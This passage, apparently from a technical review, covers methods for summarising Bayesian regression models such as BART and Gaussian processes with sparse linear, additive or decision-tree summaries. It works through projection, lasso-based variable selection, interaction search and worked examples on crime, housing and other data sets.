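The squared term compares complete predictions, so one coefficient can increase to compensate for removing a correlated input. Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and both have a posterior mean coefficient of 0.5. The predictions then have variance 0.95. Deleting the second input and leaving the first coefficient at 0.5 produces an error with variance 0.25, or 26% of the original variance. Raising the first coefficient to 0.95 reduces this to 5%. A rule that examines each coefficient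 separately can't make this adjustment.

### The adaptive lasso and double shrinkage

Finding the exact minimum requires comparing every subset of the inputs. There are 32,768 subsets of 15 inputs and more than a billion of 30. Hahn and Carvalho therefore replace the count of inputs with a lasso penalty and run standard lasso software with the fitted values Xβ̄ as the outcomes. The software returns a sequence of solutions as λ changes, which leaves about p candidate lists of inputs to choose from. Hahn and Carvalho stress that the accuracy of this replacement is only a computational matter, because the statistical inference ended when the posterior was computed.

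The ordinary lasso has a side effect, though. The prior has already pulled β̄ towards zero, and the lasso pulls the coefficients it keeps further in the same direction. Hahn and Carvalho call this double shrinkage. Their remedy is the adaptive lasso, which divides each coefficient's penalty by the size of its posterior mean:

$$\arg\min_b \Big\{ \sum_j \frac{\lambda}{|\bar\beta_j|}|b_j| + \frac{1}{n}\|X\bar\beta - Xb\|^2 \Big\}.$$

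Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variance 1 and posterior mean coefficients of 2 and 0.2. An ordinary lasso strong enough to remove the smaller coefficient also shrinks the larger one to 1.8, while the adaptive lasso can remove the smaller one and leave the larger one at 1.98. Penalising the exact number of nonzero coefficients would leave the larger one at 2, so double shrinkage comes from the lasso approximation to that penalty, not from the loss itself.

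### When to stop removing inputs

Hahn and Carvalho choose λ by looking at how much predictive accuracy each list loses. With all variables centred at zero, they define the variation explained by a list as

$$\rho_\lambda^2 = \frac{n^{-1}\|X\beta\|^2}{n^{-1}\|X\beta\|^2 + \sigma^2 + n^{-1}\|X\beta - Xb_\lambda\|^2}.$$

The quantity ρ²_λ is like an ordinary R² that counts the summary's errors as extra noise. The coefficients b_λ stay fixed while β and σ² vary over the posterior draws, so ρ²_λ has a posterior distribution for each list of inputs. The analyst reports the smallest list whose 90% interval for ρ²_λ contains the posterior mean of the same quantity for β̄, which keeps every input.

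The 90% level is a convention, as Hahn and Carvalho acknowledge. The rule's choice also depends on the amount of data, not only on the accuracy lost by shortening the list. A wide posterior gives wide intervals, so short lists pass easily. In a protein data set with 96 observations and 88 inputs, the rule chose seven inputs. When they fitted the model to only 80 of the observations, lists of four or five inputs became competitive. With a very large data set, the intervals would be so narrow that the rule could keep inputs of no practical importance.

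### The US crime data

Hahn and Carvalho's main example has 15 predictors of the crime rate and one observation for each of 47 US states. They fitted a linear regression under three priors: the horseshoe and two that give each coefficient some probability of being zero. The estimates of variation explained differed considerably between priors, but the rule chose the same seven predictors each time: the share of young men, schooling, police spending, the nonwhite share of the population, unemployment among older men, inequality and the probability of imprisonment.

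The median probability model was less stable, with 11 inputs under one prior and 7 under another. The four extra inputs had probabilities of 0.51 or 0.52 under the first prior and 0.39 to 0.45 under the second, so a modest change of prior moved all four across the 0.5 threshold. Adding them raised the ordinary R² of a least-squares fit only from 82.6% to 85.4%.

One data set can't establish that the new rule is generally more stable, and in the 96-observation protein data the median probability model chose the same inputs as the rule. The diabetes data that Hahn and Carvalho also analyse (442 patients, 10 inputs) are a stronger reason to look at prediction. Sex had a 0.98 probability of a nonzero coefficient, yet removing it from a five-input list lowered the R² only from 50.8% to 49.2%, so a reader who wants a short list loses little by leaving it out.

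Woody and colleagues later summarised the same crime data with six inputs. Like Hahn and Carvalho, they used the horseshoe prior and the adaptive lasso, but they judged the lists of inputs by summary R² and interval inflation. The six inputs reproduced about 95% of the variation in the full model's predictions and widened prediction intervals by about 5%. In this example, the list changed with the stopping criterion but not with the prior.

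Two of the 15 inputs, Po1 and Po2, are police spending in successive years and are highly correlated. In the full model, the posterior for each of their coefficients has two peaks, one near zero and one well away from it, because police spending predicts crime but the data aren't enough to determine which year's figure matters. When the summary shrinks from ten inputs to nine, Po2 drops out, and the projected posterior for Po1 loses its peak near zero, with all the probability moving to larger values.

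The projection formula explains this. For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.99, projecting onto the first alone gives the coefficient β₁ + 0.99β₂. A draw with coefficients (1, 0) becomes 1 and a draw with (0, 1) becomes 0.99, so two widely separated peaks merge into one. Woody and colleagues describe this as a gain in power, but the gain comes from replacing the original coefficient with one that is easier to estimate. The new coefficient measures what Po1 predicts when it also stands in for Po2, and the data are no more informative than before about each year's separate contribution.

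### Projecting or refitting

Once the list is fixed, Woody and colleagues project each draw of the full model's fitted values onto the chosen inputs. They use the term "posterior hacking" for fitting an ordinary regression to the outcomes with only those inputs, because it uses the outcomes once to choose the list and again to estimate the coefficients, then treats the list as if it had been known all along. On the crime data, the intervals from projection were wider than those from refitting, and their centres were closer to zero.

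They attribute the extra width to uncertainty about the model, which the refit ignores. But the comparison changed two things at once, because the full model had a horseshoe prior and the refit a flat one. With flat priors in both models and the same noise variance, the two methods would in fact give identical results. Let X_η contain the columns for the chosen inputs. The residuals of the full least-squares fit are orthogonal to every input, so projecting its fitted values onto X_η gives the same coefficients as regressing the outcomes on X_η directly:

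$$(X_\eta^\top X_\eta)^{-1} X_\eta^\top X\hat\beta = (X_\eta^\top X_\eta)^{-1} X_\eta^\top y.$$

The covariance matrix is σ²(X_ηᵀX_η)⁻¹ in both cases. The differences in the crime data must therefore come from the priors and the estimates of σ². Under the horseshoe, the full model is uncertain about which coefficients are close to zero, and projection carries that uncertainty into the summary. Projection doesn't create any extra caution if the full model has none. (Whether the intervals cover the truth as often as they should is a separate question.)

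### Projection predictive inference

A second line of work developed from Lindley's paper. Goutis and Robert (1998) proposed replacing each posterior draw of the full model with the parameters that bring a smaller model's predictive distribution closest to that draw's, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The method applies to yes-or-no, count and continuous outcomes. Piironen and colleagues show that for common generalised linear models, such as linear, logistic and Poisson regression, finding these parameters amounts to fitting the smaller model by maximum likelihood, with the full model's expected outcomes in place of the observed ones.

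For a linear summary with normal noise, the coefficients are the same as under squared error. The projection adds a new noise variance. If a draw has fitted values f and noise variance σ², the smaller model's noise variance is

$$\sigma_\perp^2 = \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{n}\|X\beta_\perp - f\|^2,$$

where β_⊥ contains the projected coefficients. Draw A from the earlier three-point example, with values (0, 1, 4), leaves 0.67 in squared errors around its best line. If σ² were 1, the projected variance would be 1 + 0.67/3, or 1.22. The output is thus a complete predictive model, with prediction intervals that allow for what the simpler function misses.

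The method builds its lists of inputs by a search. Forward search starts with no inputs and at each step adds the one that brings the smaller model's predictions closest to the full model's. A complete search with 15 inputs takes 121 projections, each of which is quick. Luo and Daniels's backward selection procedure, which refits BART after removing each candidate input, needs 105 BART fits for 15 inputs. Software can save more time by grouping similar posterior draws and projecting one average per group. McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in projection predictive inference*, usually find that 20 groups are enough for the search, and they project all the draws only for the final list.

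With more than about 40 inputs, they suggest first running a lasso search to find an upper limit on the length of the list. Piironen and colleagues use the lasso only to order the inputs. They then remove the penalty and project again, which avoids double shrinkage without the adaptive weights.

The stopping rule departs most clearly from Hahn and Carvalho. It goes back to the data and asks how well each list predicts outcomes that the model hasn't seen. The usual score is the expected log predictive density, estimated by leaving out one observation at a time:

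$$\mathrm{elpd} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i}),$$

where y₋ᵢ denotes all outcomes except the ith. Refitting the full model n times would be slow, so the software reweights the existing posterior draws, giving less weight to a draw the better it fits the omitted outcome. One rule selects the smallest list whose score is within one standard error of the full model's. Another allows a difference of up to 4. McLatchie and colleagues prefer the second, which they found more stable in experiments whose results they do not give.

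A forum answer about the software, *Projpred*, notes that the standard error can become very small when there are many observations, and recommends using the fixed difference or a measure of average predictive probability in that case. Hahn and Carvalho's 90% rule has the same weakness as the standard-error rule, because both compare lost accuracy with statistical uncertainty and not with how much accuracy the user is willing to lose.

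Cross-validation also has to account for the search for variables. McLatchie and colleagues predicted body fat in 251 people from 13 measurements, and models using more than about five of the measurements appeared to predict better than the full model. This advantage was misleading because the search had used the same observations that were later used to evaluate the models it chose. When smaller models appear to outperform the full model in this way, they recommend repeating the search within each cross-validation fold.

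Piironen and colleagues observe that because no full model is perfect, a smaller one can differ from it and still predict equally well. Checking the smaller model against the data can show this, but a comparison with the full model alone can't, because the difference lowers summary R². Fitting to a good full model's predictions still helps, because it filters out noise. In a simulation with 30 observations and 500 inputs, of which 150 were relevant, they ranked the inputs twice, first by correlation with the outcomes and then by correlation with a full model's predictions. The second ranking separated relevant from irrelevant inputs much better. The simulation favoured this ranking, since a single hidden signal generated all the relevant inputs and the full model used a few combined components well suited to finding it.

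The R package *projpred* implements the method. According to its manual, *Projection Predictive Feature Selection* (2025), the package handles generalised linear models with or without group-level and additive terms, and some models for ordered or unordered categories. McLatchie and colleagues write that the full model doesn't have to resemble the smaller one and could, for example, be BART.

### Effect size analogs

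Kernel regression, the family that includes Gaussian processes, does not produce a coefficient for each input. *Bayesian Approximate Kernel Regression with Variable Selection*, by Crawford, Wood and colleagues, defines a substitute, the "effect size analog", which is the input's coefficient in a linear projection of the fitted function. The projection includes every input, without penalising their number or searching over subsets. It suits a geneticist who wants to rank thousands of inputs.

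An input can have a large effect on the function and still have an analog of zero. In the earlier example by Horiguchi and colleagues, with independent uniform inputs, the product (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) accounts for a quarter of the variance, but the best linear coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are both zero. An analyst who applied Hahn and Carvalho's loss to a linear summary of that function would also omit both inputs.

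### Fitting the fit

Carvalho, Hahn and McCulloch (2021) avoid this problem by separating the choice of inputs from the requirement that the summary be linear. The online course notes *Variable selection* describe their steps. The analyst fits BART to all the inputs and computes its fitted values. The analyst then fits a large regression tree to those values using each input alone, and keeps the input with the highest R². Next, the analyst tries every pair that includes that input, then every triple that includes the best pair, and so on until the R² is high enough. If there are few inputs, the analyst can try all subsets instead.

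Large trees usually overfit because they follow the noise in the outcomes. According to the notes, they are safe here because BART has already removed most of that noise. This holds when the tree has all the inputs it needs. When some are missing, the tree can't split on them, so their effects act like noise. A tree with one leaf per case can even reproduce the fitted values exactly from any single input, relevant or not, if no two cases share a value of that input. The analyst therefore has to limit the size of the trees or measure R² at input points that weren't used to grow them.

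Stepwise search can also miss a pure interaction. In the example above, x₃ explains 75% of the variance and enters first. Adding only x₁ or only x₂ should then explain nothing more, because the product averages to zero over the missing input. Adding both explains the remaining 25%. Trying all subsets would find the pair, as would starting with every input and removing them one at a time.

The notes suggest running BART again with only the chosen inputs to obtain uncertainty estimates for them. Woody and colleagues object to this kind of second fit.

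### Short lists and complete lists

The methods differ in what they produce, so the choice between them depends mostly on what the user needs.

| Method | How it chooses inputs | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn and Carvalho | Squared difference from the full model's average predictions, plus a charge per input | One short linear function |
| Woody and colleagues | The same search, judged by summary R² and interval inflation | A short linear function with intervals |
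| Projection predictive inference | Closeness to the full model's predictive distribution, then accuracy on omitted data | A smaller model that makes its own predictions |
| Effect size analog | No search | One coefficient and posterior for every input |
| Fitting the fit | R² of a large tree fitted to BART's predictions | An ordered list that can include curved effects and interactions |

All of the searches look for a small set of inputs that is sufficient for prediction, which may leave out many relevant inputs. McLatchie and colleagues illustrate this with data on 395 Portuguese students and 30 predictors of their grades. Weekday and weekend alcohol consumption carry similar information, so a set containing one could predict about as well with the other in its place. An input's absence from the set is therefore no evidence that it is unrelated to the outcome.

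A researcher who wants to find every input related to the outcome has a multiple-testing problem, and McLatchie and colleagues see no clear advantage in using projection for it. The shuffling test of Bleich and colleagues is better suited to this goal, although it has difficulties with binary inputs. The R package for BART described in *bartMachine* (2013) implements the test with three thresholds of varying strictness and averages each input's share of the splits over several fits.

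Neither kind of list identifies causes. *Student grades and variable selection with projpred*, a worked example of the package, warns that the selected inputs are unlikely to have direct causal effects on grades. It treats them as candidates for a later study that could include interventions.

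## When is an additive summary enough, and how are missing interactions found?

Using fewer inputs makes a linear summary shorter, but each input's effect is still a straight line. An additive summary gives every input its own curve. A partially additive summary gives a chosen pair of inputs a joint surface and keeps separate curves for the rest.

A linear summary shows whether the prediction tends to rise or fall with an input, and by how much per unit. An additive summary can also show where the trend levels off or reverses. *Load and prepare California housing data*, a worked example for the *possum* package, fits BART to the log house values of 7,481 census tracts and summarises the fit with five curves. The income curve averages zero. At a median household income of about $19,000 it is −0.62, with a 95% band from −0.66 to −0.58, which lowers the predicted house value by about 46% compared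 with a tract where the curve is at zero.

The additive form forces that 46% to be the same in San Francisco and Fresno. Checking whether it differs requires a joint term for income and location.

### A slope that changes sign

Woody and colleagues compare linear and additive summaries on the simulated grid from the earlier discussion of interval inflation. The true function is the sum of two sigmoids, which are S-shaped ramps from 0 to 1:

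$$f(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x_1 - 2x_2}} + \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_1 + 4x_2}}.$$

Both inputs run from −2 to 2 in 50 steps. Replacing straight lines with curves raised summary R² only from 75.9% to 82.4%.

In the formula, the effect of x₂ depends on x₁, and these summaries leave that out. Moving x₂ from −2 to −1 raises f from 1.50 to 1.88 when x₁ is 2, but lowers it from 1.00 to 0.88 when x₁ is −2. An additive function has to change by the same amount for every x₁, and the best one rises by about 0.15. The best linear function falls by about 0.13, because it also has to use the same slope for every x₂.

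Woody and colleagues describe both summaries as ways of averaging partial derivatives. The partial derivative of f with respect to x₂ is the rate at which f changes when x₂ moves and x₁ stays fixed. On a complete grid, the best additive curve for x₂ is the average of f over all values of x₁, minus a constant. Its slope at each point is therefore the average partial derivative there:

$$h_2'(x_2) = \operatorname{average\ over\ } x_1 \operatorname{\ of\ } \frac{\partial f(x_1, x_2)}{\partial x_2}.$$

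This average is about 0.12 at both ends of the range and −0.52 in the middle, so the curve rises, drops steeply and rises again. The linear summary then averages these slopes over x₂ as well. Least squares doesn't weight them equally. For an input spread evenly from −2 to 2, the slope at t gets a weight proportional to 4 − t², which is largest in the middle and zero at the ends. The result is −0.13, although the partial derivative itself ranges from about −1 to 0.5. (These figures are for the true function, without a smoothness penalty. The curves fitted to the Gaussian process will differ slightly.)

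### How the curves are built

Woody and colleagues build each curve from a thin plate regression spline. A full thin plate spline has one basis function per data point and a penalty on bending, while the regression version keeps only the few basis functions that capture most of the possible variation. They keep ten basis functions per input, and requiring each curve to average zero reduces these to the nine mentioned earlier.

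For a pair of inputs, the summary uses a two-dimensional spline with 30 basis functions. Its penalty adds up the squared second derivatives in every direction, like the energy needed to bend a thin metal plate. The penalty treats one unit of either input the same way, which is reasonable when both are on the same scale. For inputs such as income in dollars and age in years, the analyst should rescale them first or use a spline with a separate penalty for each.

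The software chooses the strength of the penalty by generalised cross-validation, an approximation to leaving out one value at a time and predicting it from the others. It minimises

$$\mathrm{GCV}(\lambda) = \frac{n \sum_i [\hat f(x_i) - \gamma(x_i)]^2}{(n - \mathrm{tr}\,P)^2},$$

where P is the smoother matrix and tr P, the sum of its diagonal entries, counts the effective number of free parameters. More flexible curves reduce the squared error in the numerator, but they also reduce the denominator, which raises the score.

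This criterion is meant for noisy outcomes, but here the software applies it to the full model's posterior mean. Most of what the curves fail to match is interaction, which the criterion treats as noise. A model with strong interactions can therefore get smoother curves than a nearly additive one, even if their average effects have the same shape.

The choice of splines seems to matter less. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, approximated neural networks on five data sets with additive functions built from either splines or small trees. The two versions reproduced the networks about equally well, though the trees followed sudden jumps better and gave more jagged curves.

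Woody's function *additive_summary* can get a curve wrong when one input's name contains another's. The code finds the columns for a curve by searching for the input's name as text, so a search for x1 also finds the columns for x10 and adds the two curves together. The function also tabulates its results one input at a time, so a joint surface needs separate plotting code. Neither problem affects the summary R² it returns.

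### The functional ANOVA decomposition

An additive summary has a simple interpretation when the inputs are independent. The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition splits any function into a constant, a main effect for each input, an interaction for each pair, and so on:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

A decomposition into main effects and interactions is not unique without further rules, because one could move part of a main effect into an interaction and leave the total unchanged. Park, Kong and Kim (2025), in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*, make it unique by requiring every component to average zero over each of its own inputs while the others stay fixed. They also build this condition into the trees of a new version of BART, so that the model itself has readable components.

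With independent inputs, the condition makes all the components uncorrelated. The average squared error of an additive function γ then separates into two parts:

$$E[(f - \gamma)^2] = E\Big[\Big(f_0 + \sum_j f_j - \gamma\Big)^2\Big] + \sum_{j<k} \mathrm{Var}(f_{jk}) + \dots$$

Only the first part depends on γ, and it is zero when γ is the constant plus the main effects. That sum is therefore the best additive summary, and its summary R² is the main effects' share of the variance of f. Adding a surface for one pair of inputs raises summary R² by that pair's share. These shares are the Sobol' indices that Horiguchi and colleagues use to rank inputs.

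The two-sigmoid grid has independent inputs, so we can split its variance this way. Straight lines account for 75.9% of the variance and the curvature of the main effects for 6.5%. The remaining 17.6% is the interaction, plus a small amount lost to smoothing.

As a smaller example of the decomposition, suppose that f is 1 if two binary inputs are both 1, and 0 otherwise, and that all four input combinations are equally common.

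| x₁ | x₂ | f | Best additive function | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In the additive summary, which has an R² of 67%, switching on either input adds 0.5. This is correct as an average, but the effect is never 0.5 in any single case. Switching on x₁ adds 1 if x₂ is on and nothing if x₂ is off.

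### When the curves can be trusted without the interaction

Whether an additive summary is enough therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. If the inputs are independent, readers can use the curves for average effects even when summary R² is low. They need a high summary R² to learn what the model predicts for a particular case.

An interaction can change the curves even when the inputs are independent. Tan and colleagues tested this with a function of ten independent inputs between −1 and 1. They trained a neural network on a purely additive version, then added interactions including x₁x₂ and |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄|. The product x₁x₂ did not change the curve for x₂, because x₁ averages zero. The other term averages 1/(2|x₄| + 1) over x₃, which peaks at x₄ = 0, and this peak appeared in the curve for x₄. The curve was still the right average, but a reader couldn't tell from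 it that the peak came from an interaction.

When the inputs are dependent, each component of the decomposition is uncorrelated only with components that use a subset of its own inputs (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026, *Generalized Functional ANOVA*). Part of an interaction between two inputs can then show up in the curves of other inputs, and the shares of the variance assigned to different pairs overlap.

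Missing interactions may have distorted an additive summary in an analysis of the 2016 US presidential election. In *Bayesian Additive Distribution Regression*, Linero, Murray and Bose (2026) fitted a tree model to vote totals from 979 areas, using seven demographic characteristics of about 9.9 million residents. They then summarised the fitted effect of those characteristics with an additive function, whose summary R² was only about 30%. The age curve was visibly nonlinear, which they suspect is a symptom of the missing interactions. If the characteristics were independent, leaving out interactions would not distort the average effect of age, but age is certainly related to employment and education. The same caution applies to their curves for income and education, which they interpret more directly.

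### Searching for the missing pair

When an additive summary falls short, Woody and colleagues fit a single regression tree to the summary residuals, f̂(x) − γ̂(x), using all the inputs. If the tree splits on x₁ and then on x₂ just below, the pair is a candidate for a joint surface. They add the surface, refit the summary and check how much summary R² has risen. If important structure remains, they can repeat the process.

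The tree has a weakness they don't discuss. It chooses one split at a time, so it can miss a pure interaction, just as a stepwise search for inputs can. In the table above, splitting the leftover column on x₁ gives two groups that each average zero, and splitting on x₂ does no better. A tree that stops when no split helps would stop immediately, although splitting on both inputs would explain the column completely.

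Real data aren't so perfectly balanced, so the tree usually finds something to split on, but its first split may have little to do with the main interaction. In Woody and colleagues' slides on California house prices, the first split separates 1% of the tracts from the rest. An analyst should let the residual tree grow several levels deep before concluding that nothing is missing.

Trying every pair avoids the problem. For inputs k and l, the summary class becomes

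$$\gamma_{kl}(x) = \alpha + \sum_{j \neq k,\, l} h_j(x_j) + h_{kl}(x_k, x_l).$$

For each pair of variables, the analyst adds an interaction term to the additive summary and fits the result to the posterior mean, then ranks the pairs by summary R². The same posterior draws serve for every candidate, so the original model doesn't need to be refitted. Subtracting the additive summary's R² from the new summary's R² within each draw gives the uncertainty of the gain. These differences can show that the extra term helps consistently even if the two R² distributions overlap.

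### The six-input simulation

Woody and colleagues tested the pair search on 400 observations from

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x_1x_2}} + \left(\frac{x_3}{3}\right)^3 + \varepsilon,$$

with a noise variance of 0.50. Three more inputs had no effect on the outcome but were correlated with the others. The two interacting inputs, x₁ and x₂, were uncorrelated with each other, and each had a correlation of 0.5 with x₃. The full model was again a Gaussian process.

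The additive summary had an R² of 61%. Adding an interaction between x₁ and x₂ raised it to about 96%, by far the largest improvement from any of the 15 possible pairs. Woody and colleagues repeated the simulation 1,000 times, and the correct pair came first in 98.9% of the repetitions.

This is a strong result for such noisy data. The true function has a variance of only about 0.09, so even a perfect model would explain roughly 15% of the variation in the outcomes. But every dataset contained exactly one interaction, and it was large, which made the search easier. The search always ranks some pair first, even if the full model has no real interactions, and the simulation doesn't measure how large the gain from a spurious pair can be. It also doesn't measure how well the search separates several weaker interactions.

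The 61% also needs careful interpretation, because the x₃ term supplies just under a quarter of the variance in the true function and the interaction supplies the rest. Some of the difference probably arises because the curves for inputs correlated with both x₁ and x₂ can imitate part of the interaction between them. The Gaussian process may also have learned the interaction less completely than the x₃ effect.

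### Reading the surface

In Woody and colleagues' summary class, the joint surface for x₁ and x₂ replaces their two separate curves, so it contains both main effects as well as any interaction. A surface that slopes steadily in one direction may therefore contain no interaction.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show how easily this misleads readers. The function in the table is a logical AND. It has the same main effects as OR (equal to 1 if at least one input is 1), and subtracting them leaves the same diagonal pattern of plus and minus 0.25 for both functions, with the signs reversed. Before the subtraction, they look like different kinds of dependence, because the surface for AND is flat with one raised corner and the surface for OR is flat with one lowered corner.

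The method separates a surface, stored as a grid of values, into a curve for each input and an interaction. It subtracts each row's average and adds it to the curve for the input that defines the rows. It then does the same for the columns, repeating both steps until every row and column averages zero. If all the cells have equal weight, one pass is enough. Otherwise, the amount still to be moved shrinks at least as fast as it would by repeated halving. The operation is linear, so an analyst can apply it to every projected draw and get a credible band for the interaction alone.

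### What the search cannot find

The search for missing interactions examines only the fitted model. If that model missed an interaction, the additive summary can have an R² near 100% and its residuals will show no sign of the interaction. The full model's prior can make such a miss more likely. Under BART's default prior, about 60% of trees have at most one split and so contain no interaction, and the model needs enough data to favour deeper trees. With few observations, a high additive R² is therefore weak evidence that the real relationship is additive.

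Tuyishimire (2018), in *Additivity Assessment in Nonparametric Models Using Ratio of Pseudo Marginal Likelihoods*, proposes dividing the inputs into two groups and fitting a sum of two BART models, one for each group, alongside an ordinary BART model that uses all the inputs. The analyst then compares how well the two fits predict observations left out one at a time. This tests whether the data support interactions between the groups, whereas summary R² measures how much interaction the fitted model contains. Each division of the inputs requires another model fit, so the method is better for testing a specific division than for searching for interactions.

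The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 15 with six inputs to 190 with 20 and 4,950 with 100. Woody and colleagues warn that their search may break down beyond about 100 inputs. They suggest selecting inputs first, though they acknowledge that the two stages are harder to describe as a single decision problem. Using a linear summary to select inputs would be risky because it can drop inputs that matter only through an interaction.

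*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that could supply a list of candidate interactions instead. The method starts from a neural network that has been pretrained on many artificial tables and can make predictions for a new table without further training. For each case in the data, it masks different combinations of inputs and identifies which interactions best explain the changes in the prediction. The interactions that appear most often become terms in an additive model.

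On 79 data sets, these terms gave better predictions on average than those from FAST, a standard search that considers only pairs. But all the data sets had fewer than ten inputs, few enough that trying every pair is easy. Jia and colleagues also fit their additive models to the observed outcomes, so their results don't show how well the chosen terms would summarise a posterior.

Their method can find interactions among three inputs, which a search over pairs can't, but these interactions are harder to display. One heat map can show a surface over two inputs, while a three-input term needs a series of maps, and more again to show its uncertainty. When Woody and colleagues summarised a model of house prices, adding a joint term for longitude, latitude and income raised the summary R² noticeably. They left it out because the gain was small compared with the loss of interpretability.

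## When does a single decision tree make a good summary?

A decision tree is a good summary when the regression function has thresholds and interactions. For example, the best additive summary of the logical AND in the earlier table has an R² of 67%, but a tree with three leaves reproduces the function exactly by splitting on x₁ and then splitting the cases with x₁ = 1 on x₂. Each leaf also defines a subgroup, which helps a reader who wants to know, say, which patients respond best to a treatment.

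A single tree approximates sloping functions poorly. Suppose f is linear in one input, which is uniformly distributed. A tree with b leaves of equal width fails to explain 1/b² of the variance, so two leaves give a summary R² of 75% and four give 94%. With more inputs, the tree soon gets too big to read. If f is the sum of five such linear terms with equal slopes and independent inputs, a tree needs 32 leaves to halve the range of every input, and its R² is still only 75%. A ten-leaf tree reaches about 49%. A linear summary reproduces f exactly with an intercept and five coefficients.

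### A preference is not a belief about the data

An analyst who wants a readable tree could also fit the model with a prior that favours small trees or short lists of rules. Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues (2019) argue against this in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework*.

They argue that a prior should describe how the data might have arisen, so a reader's wish for a short explanation doesn't belong in it. A buyer might find a four-leaf tree convenient, but that is no evidence that house prices follow one. If the wish goes into the prior anyway, the posterior favours simple functions for a reason unrelated to houses. Its intervals then no longer describe what the analyst knows about f, and its predictions may get worse.

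The resulting balance between accuracy and simplicity also need not suit the reader. A prior usually loses influence as data accumulate, but the reader's tolerance for complexity does not change. Afrabandpey and colleagues add that for some models, such as neural networks, it is hard to write down a prior that favours readable versions.

Afrabandpey and colleagues conclude that the prior should describe only the data, and that the preference for simplicity belongs in a utility function applied after the fit. Hahn and Carvalho had made the same division for linear regression. Afrabandpey and colleagues accept, however, that simplicity belongs in the prior when it describes the process being modelled. For example, a biologist who believes that a gene switches on above some threshold has a good reason to use a tree as the model itself.

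### Growing and pruning the tree

For each posterior draw, the utility favours the tree whose predictive distribution is closest to the full model's, with a charge of α for each of its b leaves:

$$\eta^{(k)} = \arg\min_{\eta} \Big\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n} \mathrm{KL}\big[p(y \mid \tilde x_i, \theta^{(k)}) \,\|\, p(y \mid \tilde x_i, \eta)\big] + \alpha b \Big\}.$$

Here θ⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the full model's parameters in draw k, and η contains the tree's splits, leaf values and noise variance. To summarise the whole function, Afrabandpey and colleagues use the training inputs as the locations x̃_i.

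Their algorithm for trees fits only one tree, using the mean m_i and variance s_i² of the full model's prediction at each location. If the tree predicts the value t_i there, with normal noise of variance τ², the quantity to minimise is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac12 \log \tau^2 + \frac{1}{2\tilde n\tau^2}\sum_i \big[s_i^2 + (m_i - t_i)^2\big] + \alpha b.$$

The best τ² is the average of the terms in square brackets. Substituting it gives half the logarithm of that average, plus the penalty for leaves. The variances s_i² are the same for every tree, so for a fixed number of leaves, minimising this expression is again least squares on the posterior mean.

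The divergence does affect how large the tree should be. If the average predictive variance is 0.1, reducing the average squared difference from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the logarithm by 0.41. If the variance is 1, the same reduction lowers it by only 0.09. So a given α allows fewer leaves when the outcomes are noisy.

The software first grows a large tree one split at a time, as CART does, choosing splits by log-likelihood and stopping when the nodes reach a minimum size. To prune the tree, it calculates how much the fit would worsen per leaf removed if each internal node were collapsed into a single leaf. It collapses the node with the smallest value and repeats the calculation, producing a sequence of smaller and smaller trees. Five-fold cross-validation then selects one tree from the sequence.

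This procedure doesn't always find the best tree. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that finding an optimal tree is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Most practical methods are heuristic, although exact algorithms have improved.

### Does fitting the model beat fitting the data?

Afrabandpey and colleagues illustrate the method with noisy observations of a smooth, rising function of one input. A tree of depth 4 (up to 16 leaves) fitted to the observations followed the noise, while a tree of the same depth fitted to a Gaussian process was much closer to the true function. Making this second tree deeper only brings it closer to the Gaussian process, so overfitting is less of a danger. However, the comparison puts the first tree at a disadvantage, because fixing its depth rules out the pruning that normally limits overfitting.

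The tests on real data are more informative. They compared trees fitted to the outcomes with trees fitted to BART's predictions, using various tree sizes and seven data sets, including baseball salaries, bike rentals and Boston house prices. Each run used 75% of a data set for training and the rest for testing, and results were averaged over 50 runs. The trees fitted to BART's predictions were more accurate at every size on every data set, except for three-leaf trees on the auto risk data. The differences were too small to be credible for the smallest trees, but became credible on all seven data sets as the trees grew.

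In a comparison on three of the data sets, more accurate full models also gave more accurate summaries. The comparison fitted trees to each of three full models: a tuned BART model, a BART model with only three trees, and a Gaussian process. The best full model was the Gaussian process for body fat and the tuned BART for the other two.

These results are good evidence for fitting a tree to BART's predictions instead of to the outcomes, but weaker evidence against interpretability priors. The "interpretability prior" in the tests was an ordinary CART tree with no posterior, so the tests don't show how a Bayesian tree model with a prior on tree size would compare.

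Afrabandpey and colleagues also compared their trees with two methods that simplify random forests. BATrees ("born-again trees") fits one tree to the forest's predictions, and node harvest keeps a weighted collection of nodes from shallow trees. The table gives the average root mean squared prediction errors, with the average number of leaves or nodes in brackets.

| Data set | Node harvest | BATrees | BART summary, 10 leaves | BART summary, 15 leaves |
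|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body fat | 5.14 (34) | 5.26 (20) | 5.15 | 5.16 |
| Baseball | 783 (36) | 1,020 (15) | 755 | 769 |
| Auto risk | 0.78 (37) | 0.79 (20) | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Bike rental | 913 (48) | 907 (34) | 934 | 904 |
| Auto mpg | 3.47 (59) | 3.39 (28) | 3.51 | 3.43 |
| Wine quality | 0.67 (51) | 0.66 (43) | 0.67 | 0.66 |

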